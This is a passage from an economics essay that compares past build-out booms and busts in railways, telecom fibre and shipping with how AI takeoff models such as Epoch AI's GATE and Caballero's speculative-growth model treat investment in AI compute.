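There is no good figure for the share of this capacity that lay idle, because companies ran trains on nearly every line they finished. Revenue per mile is a better measure of the excess. Between 1845 and 1850 railway revenue roughly doubled, but the network grew to about two and a half times its length, so revenue per mile fell by around a fifth. During the 1850s revenue doubled again while the network grew by about half. By this measure, demand had caught up about a decade after the height of the boom. Shareholders who bought at the top and held on waited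 much longer to recover their money.

### The American telecom boom

The US Congress opened telecommunications to more competition in 1996, just as the internet was becoming popular. Companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country, and telecom capital spending peaked in 2000 at just over 1% of national output. Britain's railway building had been several times larger relative to its economy. Fortune (2026) puts AI spending at 2–3% of US output for the next few years, which is between the two.

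Telecom investors had an unusually clear but mistaken belief about demand. Executives and analysts repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the claim even appeared in government reports. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) found that traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but had since slowed to roughly doubling each year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year and by almost 2,000 in three years, whereas doubling every year multiplies it by 8 in three years.

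Telecom investors extrapolated traffic growth rather than profits. Many of the new carriers had never earned a good return, so a rule that raises spending only after high returns would not have produced their investment. Share prices, rather than past returns, encouraged them to invest. To reproduce the telecom boom, a model needs investors who extrapolate traffic growth or respond to share prices.

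Building a national network took about three years. Level 3, a new carrier, started in 1998 and had largely finished by early 2001, after the market had started to fall. Its competitors had built along many of the same routes. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and telecom shares fell further. Several carriers went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom. Telecom capital spending had fallen by more than half by 2003.

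Estimates from 2001 and 2002 suggested that well under a tenth of long-distance fibre was in use, but this exaggerates the waste because most of the cost of a cable route is in digging. A company that opens a trench may as well lay far more strands than it needs, since each extra strand adds little to the cost, so an idle strand is a much smaller loss than an idle AI chip.

Better equipment also enlarged the glut after the cable was laid, because engineers learned to send more wavelengths of light down each strand. If traffic starts at 5% of capacity and doubles every year, it fills a fixed capacity in a little over four years. If better equipment raises capacity by 50% a year, filling it takes more than ten. Bandwidth prices collapsed, and much of the fibre was still unused in the second half of the decade.

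Better algorithms have a similar effect on installed chips. The analogy is limited, because fibre lasts for decades and surplus chips would wear out much sooner.

In the American railroad bust of 1873, funding failed first. According to EconoFact, an economics website, railroad companies borrowed heavily to build new lines, and many went bankrupt when they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted. One of New York's largest banks also failed, and the panic of 1873 followed. Lenders can stop a build-out whatever its owners think of the returns, and they often do so suddenly. The return-chasing rule doesn't include lenders, so it would probably make such a bust too gradual.

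### How often build-outs end in a bust

The shipping, railway and telecom booms are a poor guide to how often booms end in a bust, because people remember them for ending in disaster. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report on Gildea's survey of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, which found some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. That median covers only the busts, so it isn't the typical fall after a boom.

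An earlier study, *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018), found almost the same proportion. It covered 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of 73% of them. The agreement means less than it appears to because the two studies measured different things. The 2018 study measured how often innovations that turned out to be important had bubbles. Gildea started with a wider set of technologies, kept those that had a build-out boom, and measured how often those booms ended badly.

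Hindsight would raise the proportion of busts in such counts, because a boom that collapsed leaves bankruptcies, inquiries and memoirs, while one that faded into steady growth may not look like a boom a century later. Greenwood, Shleifer and You avoided this problem in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by using a mechanical rule. They took every US industry since the 1920s whose shares had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of the 40 episodes, shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. That is about half, compared with three quarters in the historical counts, though the periods, industries and definitions differ.

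With 200 cases, chance alone could move Gildea's figure by about six percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because the cases aren't independent. Railway booms in neighbouring countries shared investors and ideas, and a financial crisis can end several booms at once.

The cases are also varied. Warren and Gildea include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s among the busts. Bicycle makers could add capacity within months, so their bust owed little to a long build delay. American power companies ordered reactors assuming that electricity demand would keep growing at about 7% a year, as it had for decades. Demand growth dropped after the 1973 oil crisis, costs rose, and the companies cancelled many of the orders. This case fits the previous section's error about demand growth, which doesn't require investors to chase returns.

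Another weakness of these base rates for a takeoff model is that the published figures mostly concern share prices. Based on them, a large fall in AI shares at some point seems more likely than not, but they are weaker evidence about whether chip spending will fall and almost no evidence about how far.

### Busts without extrapolation

Several economists have shown that a boom and bust can happen even if investors make the best possible use of what they know. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology whose productivity is uncertain. At first only a few firms use it, so its failure would hurt the economy very little, and investors demand little extra return for the risk. If the technology does well, the whole economy begins to adopt it. Its risks then affect everyone, so investors demand a higher return, and share prices fall even though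 the technology has succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found similar patterns in American railroad shares before 1861 and in internet shares around 2000.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), by the same economists, argues that uncertainty about growth also raises share prices. If investors require a return of 10%, a share that will pay 1 next year, with payments growing at 5% a year for ever, is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 20. If growth will instead be either 2% or 8%, with equal chances, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50, which averages about 31. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the price drops by 36%, even though expected growth has not changed and nobody has made a mistake.

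Both arguments are mainly about share prices, and they explain capacity less well. In the 2009 model, prices fall as the economy adopts the new technology, so investment in it should be rising while prices fall. But telecom spending fell by more than half, and railway spending in Britain fell by even more. A higher required return might explain some of the fall in spending, but it doesn't explain why companies had laid several cables along the same route.

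*Informational Overshooting, Booms, and Crashes* (Zeira, 1999) models demand directly. Firms know the market has a limit, but they don't know where it is until they reach it. Suppose the limit lies somewhere between 100 and 200 units, with every value equally likely. At the start, the best estimate is 150. Once sales have reached 160 without hitting the limit, it must lie between 160 and 200, so the best estimate rises to 180. Growth has given firms good reason to be more optimistic. If the limit turns out to be 161, the estimate drops from about 180 to 161 almost at once, and any capacity firms have ordered beyond that is surplus.

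An outsider would have trouble telling Zeira's firms from extrapolators in a single market, because both expect more after a good run. Across many markets, the errors of Zeira's firms average out, because the firms are too optimistic where the limit is low and too pessimistic where it is high. Extrapolators are too optimistic after a good run even on average.

Learning can also make investment less stable. In the years before 2008, world trade boomed and container shipping companies ordered large numbers of ships. Many were delivered after the financial crisis, when trade was weak, leaving the companies with too many ships and little profit (Jeon, 2017). Jeon built a model in which companies don't know how demand behaves and learn about it over time. With a build delay of two to four years, learning amplifies the investment cycle, because a run of good years raises companies' estimates of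 normal demand as well as their earnings. Companies that respond sensibly to limited evidence can therefore look like extrapolators. Few people foresaw the 2008 crisis, so the glut that followed doesn't by itself show that shipowners forecast badly.

### Telling the explanations apart

Predictable forecast errors are the most direct evidence for extrapolation, which is why the survey of finance chiefs matters. But economists usually look for such errors using decades of data that investors didn't have at the time. A shipowner in 1980 couldn't have known exactly how fast a boom tends to fade without seeing the next thirty years of freight rates. A fairer test would forecast each year's returns using only earlier data. If high orders still predicted low returns, shipowners could have foreseen them.

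Order books would help to distinguish competition neglect from the other explanations. The amount of capacity under construction is often public, as it was for British railways. Investors who understand their market should order less when competitors have a lot on the way, even if returns are still high, while those who neglect competition will respond to returns and hardly at all to the order book. In the previous section's worked example, attention to existing orders removed the overshoot, which gives an idea of how much this could matter.

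The timing of a crash also helps distinguish the two explanations. In Zeira's model, prices fall when firms discover the limit of demand, so a crash should coincide with bad news about demand. With competition neglect, returns fall when new capacity opens, even if customers keep buying as much as expected. British railways fit competition neglect fairly well, since revenue kept growing while revenue per mile fell. American telecom is harder to classify, because traffic kept doubling but investors had expected far more.

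The explanations may also apply at different stages of an industry's life. Extrapolation is the more convincing explanation in dry bulk shipping, because the industry has been through many cycles with much the same kind of ship, and owners could have learned from them that booms end. Someone who bought railway shares in 1845, by contrast, had one earlier boom to learn from, and it had ended well.

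## Why most takeoff models contain no bust

Investment never collapses in the best-known takeoff models, although by historical counts between half and three quarters of comparable booms ended badly. This is little evidence about AI, because the models' investment rules could hardly produce a bust. Most modellers set the path of spending in advance or tie it to the size of the economy. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, a planner chooses how much to invest, and in the basic version the planner knows the future.

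### Fixed trends and fixed shares

Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* is an older example of a fixed trend. It extrapolates investment, algorithmic progress and hardware efficiency, and lets users adjust the result. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. Over the same period, the company shifts compute away from external deployment, which earns revenue, and towards its own research. Return-chasing investors would care a good deal about that shift, but because the trend is fixed, it doesn't affect how much anyone builds.

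The AI Futures Project's current model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, also takes compute as an input. Its equations turn compute and research labour into AI progress, but progress doesn't affect spending. Whitfill and colleagues likewise based their compute path on OpenAI's past spending and forecasts, then asked how much a slowdown would delay progress. In both models, spending slumps only if the person running the model enters a slump as an input.

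Davidson's 2023 model comes closer to describing investors. The share of world output that goes to AI chips grows at a preset rate until AI can automate a certain fraction of tasks. Investors then recognize AI's potential, and the share grows faster until it reaches a ceiling. But these investors respond to AI's abilities rather than its earnings, so idle capacity would not slow their spending. And because AI in the model never loses an ability, they never return to their earlier behavior.

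Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a standard rule from growth theory, in which investment is a constant share s of output:

I(t) = s × Y(t)

Under this rule investment can halve only if output halves, so it could not have reproduced the American telecom bust.

These rules allow a glut, but no investor reacts to it. In the fast market from the delay equation, demand growth drops from 0.5 to 0.3 a period. If investors stick to the old trend, capacity reaches 2.2 times its break-even level after four periods. With the returns assumed there, this capacity loses money even before counting the cost of the chips, yet investors keep adding more at the old rate. The model's output would still show effective compute arriving on schedule.

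| Model | Investment rule | What happens to spending if returns fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's direct approach model | fixed trend | nothing |
| AI 2027 compute forecast | fixed trend | nothing |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | compute path set in advance | nothing |
| Davidson (2023) | rising share of output, faster once AI is capable enough | falls only if output falls |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | constant share of output | falls only if output falls |
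| *GATE* | planner maximises welfare | the planner has already allowed for it |

The history of these models partly explains their rules. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model and *GATE* both took their method for estimating the compute that advanced AI needs from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra wanted to know when there would be enough effective compute to train an AI that matched the human brain. For that question, spending is just one of several quantities that rise towards a threshold, so a modeller has little reason to ask whether investors will be satisfied along the way.

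### How GATE's planner invests

In *GATE*, the planner divides each year's world output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also decides how much compute to use for training and how much for running models. The aim is to maximise the sum, over all future years t, of

e^(−(β − n)t) × [c(t)^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person, β is the discount rate (5% by default), n is population growth (0.25%), and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. A planner who expects AI to make everyone rich therefore has a reason to consume more now and invest less. In practice the gains from automation swamp this.

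The program's solution method assumes perfect foresight. It starts with a guess at the whole path, with five free choices a year for 160 years, and adjusts all 800 numbers together until welfare stops improving. The planner sets spending for 2027 and 2031 in the same calculation and never revises the plan after seeing how things turned out.

The planner may still choose to invest less in some later year, for instance once AI can do every task and further training has no purpose. This fall in investment would not be a bust as defined here, because the planner would have foreseen it when buying the chips.

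Early returns in *GATE* are poor. When Epoch AI launched the model, it reported that investment comes well before AI produces much value, since the planner invests to reach full automation sooner. Judged by earnings alone, those first years would look like overinvestment. Return-chasing investors on the same path would see their chips earning little and stop buying, whereas the planner continues because the plan never depended on early earnings.

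Compute in *GATE* grows with new purchases and wears out at 30% a year. Epoch AI based that rate on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The rate is nearly twice that in the earlier examples, and faster wear shortens a glut. If firms bought no new compute, a 49% surplus would be almost gone within a year.

Building quickly is expensive in the model. Let z be the compute that the planner adds in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. The cost, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at current prices without any rush, is

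[(1 + τz)^χ − 1] / (τχ)

with defaults of τ = 2 years and χ = 4. Adding half the existing stock costs 1.9 times the value of that stock, and adding the whole of it costs 10 times. For ordinary capital the model has a milder, quadratic cost, z + z²/2, under which the same two additions cost 0.6 and 1.5 times the value of the stock.

The steep cost of rapid expansion gives the planner a strong reason to build smoothly. Adding half the initial stock in each of two years costs 3.75 times the initial stock's value, even if the second year gets no benefit from the larger stock. Adding all of it in one year and nothing in the next costs 10 times that value. The steep cost would also restrain return-chasing investors, because chips would become more expensive whenever they all ordered at once. Some of the model's smoothness might therefore remain if these investors replaced the planner.

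But the same equation removes one cause of overshoot by turning construction delays into an extra cost. Epoch AI justifies this cost partly by the time it takes to build a chip factory, 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. In the model, whatever the planner pays for is available by the next yearly step, so *GATE* has no backlog of orders like the one that caused the overshoot in the delay equation.

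### The two add-ons about investment

Epoch AI knew that an all-knowing planner was a strong assumption and built two optional add-ons to soften it. The first, the R&D wedge, makes the planner underrate research. This imitates a private firm, which has less reason than a planner to do research because competitors and customers also benefit from it. With a wedge of ξ, the planner treats each dollar of research spending as only 1/ξ of a dollar.

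In *GATE*, even a large wedge lowers the planner's expected progress only modestly, because returns to research spending diminish very quickly. Progress depends on that spending raised to the power 0.14, so if the planner divides spending by 10 inside the formula, expected progress falls to 10^(−0.14), or about 72%, of its true value. The wedge also does not change the planner's view of hardware purchases. This may explain why *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that a wedge of 10 barely changed investment in the first year.

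The wedge makes the planner's expectations too pessimistic, and the planner never corrects them. The program computes the whole plan under the false belief and then carries it out, even as research turns out better than expected. If a user could set the wedge below one, the planner would overrate research and spend too much on it, but would still follow the plan to the end. Epoch AI considered having the planner solve the problem again every year but decided that this would take too much computation. With an optimistic planner, that version might have produced a cutback.

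The uncertainty add-on gives the planner several possible curves linking compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves all rise together at first, but only the true one continues to full automation, and the others level off before that. Whenever AI passes the level where a false curve flattens, the planner rules out that curve and plans again.

Suppose the planner starts with three equally likely curves, which end with AI automating 30%, 60% and 100% of tasks. The average of these is 63%. Once AI passes 30%, the first curve is ruled out and the average rises to 80%. Once it passes 60%, only the curve ending in full automation is left. The planner therefore invests cautiously at first and has reason to invest more each time a curve is ruled out.

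The planner's starting beliefs are rational. The planner initially sees a one-in-three chance that AI will stall at 30%, which would cut the estimate by 33 points, and a two-in-three chance that it won't, which would raise the estimate by 17. Weighted by probability, the two changes cancel out, as they should for a good forecaster. But the add-on simulates only the case in which AI doesn't stall. The planner learns much like the firms in Zeira's model, except that here there is no limit to hit.

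Epoch AI explains in a footnote to *GATE* that the true curve must lead to AI that can do everything, because the model is meant for studying that transition. That is a fair choice of subject. But the paper also describes the add-on as showing how surprise breakthroughs "(or disappointments)" change investment, and a disappointment can't occur under the footnote's rule.

### What would happen if automation stalled

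Even a fully rational planner would cut investment if AI progress actually levelled off. Suppose the economy can use 100 units of compute today. Next year, AI is equally likely to stall, leaving that number at 100, or to advance, raising it to 400. The planner has to build before knowing which will happen. Each unit costs 1 and, if used, pays back 3 over its life.

Every unit beyond the first 100 then has an expected payback of 1.5, which is more than it costs, so the planner should build 300 more. If AI stalls, three quarters of the capacity is idle. Because 30% of the stock wears out each year, it falls from 400 units to 280, 196, 137 and then 96, and the planner buys nothing for almost four years. The result is an overshoot, a glut and a severe bust, even though the original decision was right. Building the extra units would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above one third.

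The planner in *GATE* would build less than this in advance, because building fast is very expensive and because η also makes the planner averse to risk. But any compute bought in the hope of further automation would become surplus if automation stopped. Some of the compute reserved for training would also lose its purpose, and the planner could add to the surplus by using it to run existing models. The model includes a cost for building quickly but none for stopping, so its cost equations would not soften the cut in investment.

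Investors can also cause a bust without any bad news, as return-chasing ones did in the earlier example of a slow market, where demand grew steadily. A bust therefore needs either bad news or a forecasting error, but not necessarily both. None of the versions of *GATE* contains what it would take:

| Version | Planner's beliefs | News during the simulation | Does the planner change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
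| Basic | correct | none | no need to |
| R&D wedge | too pessimistic about research | better than expected | no |
| Uncertainty | unsure how far automation will go | always good | yes, towards more optimism |

Little new theory would be needed for a version in which the true curve could level off. The planner already considers this possible, and the program already keeps a separate plan for each set of curves that remain possible. Epoch AI would mainly have to let the simulation follow a history in which the curve levels off.

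### What the models leave out

The planner places every order for chips and so knows about them all, which means competition neglect can't arise. Epoch AI also acknowledges that *GATE* has no prices, wages or interest rates. In a real glut, rival firms with chips already installed would keep selling computing at any price above their running costs, so the price could stay below full cost for years.

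These models also have no debt, because one representative household stands for everyone. A bad investment lowers the household's consumption, but it can't bankrupt a firm or make lenders refuse new loans, as happened to American railroads in 1873. Outside the R&D wedge, nobody in these models holds a mistaken belief about the future. A recent model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which optimism about AI can fade before the expected gains arrive, is one of the few exceptions.

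Competition among firms would not by itself produce a bust. In an outside review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that if markets are complete enough, the market outcome matches the planner's, apart from the effects of research spillovers. Markets are complete when people can trade against every risk in advance. Thousands of firms with correct expectations would then together build what one planner would. Golub also described how competition might lead to overinvestment without any mistaken beliefs. If the winner takes most of the market, each firm has a reason to overspend on research to improve its chance of becoming the monopolist.

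In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), a podcast in which two economists discuss the model, Benzell raised the related problem that competing laboratories train similar models separately, so much of their training compute duplicates other laboratories' work. He suggested dividing the model's training figures by five to account for five leading laboratories. Fradkin guessed that underinvestment was still the bigger problem, because developers capture so little of the benefit of a general-purpose technology. They may both be right, since an industry can spend too little in total and still waste much of what it spends.

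These models assume that no bust occurs rather than showing it. A modeller could show it by giving investors a return-chasing rule and a build delay, and finding that demand grows fast enough to use the surplus capacity. The delay equation gives this kind of result when each 1% of extra capacity immediately raises demand by at least 1%, a condition that could be tested against data on AI and found false. The investment path in *GATE* offers no such test, because it would be the same whether or not real investors tended to overbuild.

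People do draw conclusions about bubbles from the model. Potlogea and Ho reported that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the simulation was $25 trillion. They argued that if this was even roughly right, actual investment was too cautious and not the product of a bubble. But the $25 trillion figure is based on what AI is worth to everyone, while a glut depends on what chips earn for their owners. AI companies could invest too little from society's point of view and still build more than their customers will pay for.

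### The case for a planner

Epoch AI gives several reasons for using a planner in *GATE*. The planner shows what the economy could do with few frictions, which gives other models a clear benchmark. Without a planner, the model would have to specify how many AI companies there are, how they compete, and who owns the ideas. Nobody knows what that will look like in ten years, so any choice would be somewhat arbitrary, and readers would have trouble telling which results came from the technology and which from the guess about markets. Epoch AI adds that the planner's path may even be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive.

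Golub called the planner "a totally reasonable place to start" and recommended publishing the paper, but also wanted Epoch AI to add more wedges, such as taxes and subsidies on investment. Golub thought this was the easiest improvement to make and that the wedges could have large effects on timelines. A wedge that raised investment would let users study overbuilding, but the model would produce a bust only if the planner later noticed the mistake.

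The benchmark argument is strongest when actual investment is near the benchmark, but here it is far below. At launch, Epoch AI called it unrealistic that AI immediately receives 20% of world output in *GATE*. The $25 trillion in the later simulation is about 26 times what TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend on everything in 2026. The model also predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called "far too aggressive to be plausible". Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand.

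The add-ons narrow the gap only a little. Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 and an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks together cut first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. They weren't sure what explained the rest of the gap, but their candidates included fear of future regulation or taxes, doubts about what it costs to automate physical work, and a human tendency to expect things to stay normal. They also allowed that investors might see something the model leaves out.

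The people who pay for data centres are evidently not following the planner's rule. They may be chasing returns, or forecasting well but expecting to capture only a small part of AI's value. We can't tell which from the size of the gap, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the planner's rule describes how investment responds to events.

Epoch AI says in its documentation that the model's results show what would follow from its assumptions, and asks users not to read them as forecasts. It describes the figures as much less reliable than the general patterns. The solver can also make errors, so Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly whenever a result looks odd. A sudden dip in investment would probably be the first result a user suspected of being an error. Golub found the curves in the online version too jagged and suggested smoothing them.

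Benzell and Fradkin objected that the online version didn't allow for a future without a takeoff. Even with the most pessimistic settings allowed, they got growth of about 10% a year by 2030. Benzell would have preferred to drop the planner and let users set the saving rate. That would be simpler, and users could enter a slump by hand. But the model would then have a fixed-share rule much like the one in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues and, like theirs, couldn't generate a bust itself.

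A modeller could also argue that short cycles have little long-run effect. *GATE* shows users 80 years, over which a few bad years for investors may hardly matter. Effective compute grows so fast that even a large loss of it would cause little delay. Benzell guessed that dividing training compute by five might delay progress by only a year, and at threefold growth a year the delay is about a year and a half.

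This is a good argument for leaving cycles out of a model of the whole century, but it works less well for the takeoff itself. Davidson's median estimate of the takeoff's length is about three years, so a slump as long as the American telecom one could last for all of it.

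## A model in which optimism builds AI capacity and may fade too soon

The planner in *GATE* invests heavily because AI is worth the investment. In Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, by contrast, investors who value capital correctly never build any AI. If they overvalue capital for long enough, they build so much of it that the economy stays richer even after prices fall back. If they lose their optimism too early, the extra capital wears out and the economy returns to where it started.

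Caballero, an economist at MIT, opens with Keynes's 1931 remark that some of the investment of 1925 to 1929 was ill-judged but that the world was still enormously richer for it. He then uses a model to work out when an AI boom could leave a similar gain.

### Capital that does workers' tasks

The return on capital normally falls as capital accumulates, because the same number of workers has to operate more machines. In Caballero's model, output is

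Y = A × Kc^α × N^(1−α), where N = 1 + γ × Kℓ

Here Kc is ordinary capital, such as factories, and N is the amount of labour. Human workers supply one unit of labour, and each unit of AI capital Kℓ supplies another γ units.

Owners can put capital into factories or AI. While total capital K is small, wages are low and AI isn't worth having. Once K passes a level called K_AI, owners add both kinds of capital in a fixed proportion. Labour per factory, counting the AI's work, then stays constant, so the payout on capital stops falling. A unit of AI capital does the work of γ workers, so the payout equals γ times the wage. In Caballero's numerical example, γ is 0.42 and the wage is 0.212, so a unit of AI capital pays 0.089 a year.

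The payout stays flat until the economy reaches K_sat, where it lacks the data or power for more AI, or its organisations can't absorb any more. After that, all extra capital is ordinary capital, and the payout falls again.

### Owners who save more as they get richer

Workers in the model spend their whole wage and own nothing. The owners of capital care about what they consume, but they also enjoy being wealthy for its own sake. If ρ is their impatience, W their wealth and θ the strength of the wealth motive, the return they need in order to hold their wealth steady is

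R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Owners require a lower return as they become wealthier. With ρ at 7% and θ at 1, they require 3.5% when their wealth is 1 and 2.3% when it is 2. AI strengthens this effect by moving income from workers, who save nothing, to owners. Caballero takes the saving behaviour from work by the economist Ludwig Straub, in which richer households spend less of each extra dollar.

If θ is zero, owners require the same return however rich they are, and the economy has only one long-run outcome. In a draft from 24 June 2026, Caballero adds that optimism would then raise the interest rate but have no effect on prices or investment. Owners without the wealth motive consume a fixed fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect, so optimism doesn't lead them to save more and fund a boom. Someone who doubts that the rich have this motive for saving therefore has reason to doubt the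 whole mechanism, whatever they think of AI.

The third ingredient is investment that rises with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital relative to its replacement cost:

growth rate of K = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Capital wears out at rate δ, and ψ sets how strongly investment responds to prices. Capital stays constant when q equals q̄ = e^(δ/ψ). In the example, δ is 5% and ψ is 0.4, so q̄ is about 1.13. Each 1% rise in q then adds about 0.4 percentage points to capital growth.

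### The low state, the high state and the threshold

The economy can come to rest where capital pays exactly what owners need to maintain it and hold it:

d(K) = q̄ × [δ + ρ / (1 + θq̄K)]

The payout d(K) on the left falls, stays flat and then falls again. The cost on the right falls steadily, because more capital makes owners richer and so content with a lower return. If there is enough room for AI, the two sides are equal at three levels of capital. Caballero calls the outer two K_L and K_H, for low and high. The middle one, K_M, is a threshold. With d_flat for the payout on the flat stretch,

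K_M = [q̄ρ / (d_flat − q̄δ) − 1] / (θq̄)

The capital figures below come from Caballero's example, and the others follow from the same parameters.

| | Low state K_L | Threshold K_M | High state K_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.150 | 1.280 | 1.534 |
| Return owners require | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 65% | 62% |

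Even in the high state, output is only 11% higher than in the low state. Most takeoff modellers have a much larger increase in mind.

Between K_L and K_M, capital earns less than its full cost, so the economy has a glut, but between K_M and K_H it earns more. An economy in the glut could escape it by building enough capital to pass K_M. The same was true in the delay equation when computing created more demand than it satisfied, but here the reason is cheaper funding.

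The price q equals q̄ at every resting point, so a price above q̄ can't last in either the high or the low state. The high state has more capital, but each unit is worth the same as in the low state.

### Why correct pricing stays at the low state

One might expect investors who foresee the high state to bid up prices today and so bring it about. They can't, because rising prices make owners richer on paper without producing any goods. Owners have to pay for investment out of their own income, which leaves them with consumption of

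c = K × [d(K) − q × ψ × ln(q)]

The higher q is, the less owners can consume. If they started from K_L with a price above q̄, the price would have to keep rising to give them the return they require. Investment would take more and more of their income until they had nothing left to consume. Investors who understand this pay only q̄, and the economy stays at K_L.

Above K_M, by contrast, owners can afford a price path all the way to K_H. Caballero proves how the economy behaves near each resting point, but assumes that the paths in between have a certain overall shape, which Caballero checked numerically for the example.

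### Optimism that fades

Now suppose investors wrongly believe that capital earns an extra return x. At each date they value capital as if x were permanent. The price rises above q̄, and investment rises with it.

Investors learn about x from a noisy signal. They are Bayesians, meaning that they weigh new evidence against what they already believed. The signal contains no extra return, so on average it disappoints them, and the belief fades:

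x(t) = x0 / (1 + h0 × t)

Here x0 is the starting belief and h0 is the initial speed of learning. Investors who are less sure of their starting belief have a higher h0, because new evidence moves them more. As evidence accumulates, each new piece changes the belief less. The belief therefore halves after 1/h0 years but takes another 2/h0 years to halve again.

If x0 is 4% and h0 is 0.5 a year, investors believe in an extra 2% after two years and 1% after six.

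### The race to the threshold

For each level of capital, Caballero works out the smallest belief that still gives investors a price path to a high state:

x*(K) = θ × (d_flat − q̄δ) × (K_M − max(K, K_AI))

Below K_AI this required belief is constant. Above K_AI it falls linearly, reaching zero at K_M, because each new unit of capital makes owners richer and so reduces the optimism needed. The boom succeeds if capital crosses K_M before the belief drops below x*. If the belief started above the required level and never faded, the boom would always succeed eventually.

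Suppose that the required belief is 1.5% on the flat part, a made-up figure. A belief stays above it for

(x0 / 1.5% − 1) / h0 years

With x0 at 4% and h0 at 0.5, optimism lasts 3.3 years. If investors learn half as fast, with h0 at 0.25, it lasts 6.7 years. Weaker optimism can last longer than stronger optimism if investors learn slowly enough. A belief of 3% with h0 at 0.1 lasts ten years, while one of 8% with h0 at 1 lasts a little over four.

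These are deadlines for reaching K_AI, the level of capital at which the required belief starts to fall. In the 3.3-year case, suppose that capital reaches K_AI after three years and would need four more to reach K_M at a steady pace. In year five, investors' belief is 1.1%, above the required 0.75%, so they succeed. If capital had taken four years to reach K_AI, they would have failed.

Assuming a steady pace is optimistic, though, because when the belief is only just above the required level, the price can be so close to q̄ that capital hardly grows. This makes a narrow escape unlikely.

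Caballero also proves that no starting belief can work if investors learn fast enough. Owners must have something left to consume, which limits how optimistic they can be and how fast they can build. In the example, capital can grow by at most about 2.5% a year, so the economy needs more than four years to get from K_L to K_M.

### Success and failure

Once capital has passed K_M, its growth no longer depends on investors' mistaken belief. As the belief fades, the price falls to its correct path and shareholders who bought near the peak may lose money, but capital still continues to K_H.

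When a boom fails, the price drops at once because the path investors were counting on is no longer possible. Firms then replace less capital than wears out, so capital gradually falls back to K_L. In the example, the remaining surplus halves only about every 19 years as capital nears K_L, so a failed boom leaves extra capital for decades.

The failure is also fairly mild. If it comes after AI has started to take over tasks, the price has already fallen to q̄, and in the example the price drops less than 1% further. Gross investment can't exceed about 7.5% of capital a year even at the height of the boom, and replacing worn-out capital takes 5%. No decline in the example comes close to the fall in American telecom spending.

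Both of Caballero's illustrated booms start with a belief of 5%, well above the 0.29% required at the start. The boom with h0 at 0.05 succeeds, and the one with h0 at 1 fails. With h0 at 1, the belief takes 16 years to fall to 0.29%, so the failed boom must last at least that long. With h0 at 0.05, the same fall would take over 300 years. Caballero says the numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data, so they shouldn't be used to guess how long an AI boom might last.

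### Who gains and who loses

In the model, workers' wages end up about 4% higher if the boom succeeds, although their share of output falls from 67% to 62%. Wages depend on the amount of ordinary capital per unit of labour, and owners build enough of it alongside the AI to keep that ratio from falling. If the boom fails, wages gradually return to their starting level but never drop below it.

This result is less comforting than it looks because the model assumes that workers are never unemployed and own no shares. Those whose tasks AI takes over find other work at once at the going wage, and a crash can't hurt workers' pensions.

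Owners carry the risk. They look rich during the boom, but they consume less to pay for it, and the actual return on their capital is exactly x below the interest rate. If the boom succeeds, they can eventually consume about 12% more than in the low state. Whether that makes up for the earlier years of lower consumption depends on how much they overinvested. In a draft from 11 June, Caballero shows that their loss grows without limit as the starting belief approaches the largest one possible, because they then consume almost nothing at the start of the boom.

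In the same draft, Caballero calls optimism a blunt instrument. A belief that will fade has to start well above the required level, so owners give up more consumption than the transition needs. An incentive that stayed just high enough, and ended once capital had passed K_M, would bring about the same transition with less lost consumption. A temporary investment subsidy might be one such incentive, though Caballero doesn't work out a policy.

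### How much depends on the numbers

In the example, the two states coexist only within a narrow range of parameters. If capital wore out at 5.2% a year instead of 5%, the high state would disappear, and no boom could have a lasting effect. At 4.8%, the low state would disappear, and investors would build up AI capital without any mistaken belief. In a draft from May, Caballero noted that faster obsolescence can eliminate the high state and that more productive AI can make it the only outcome.

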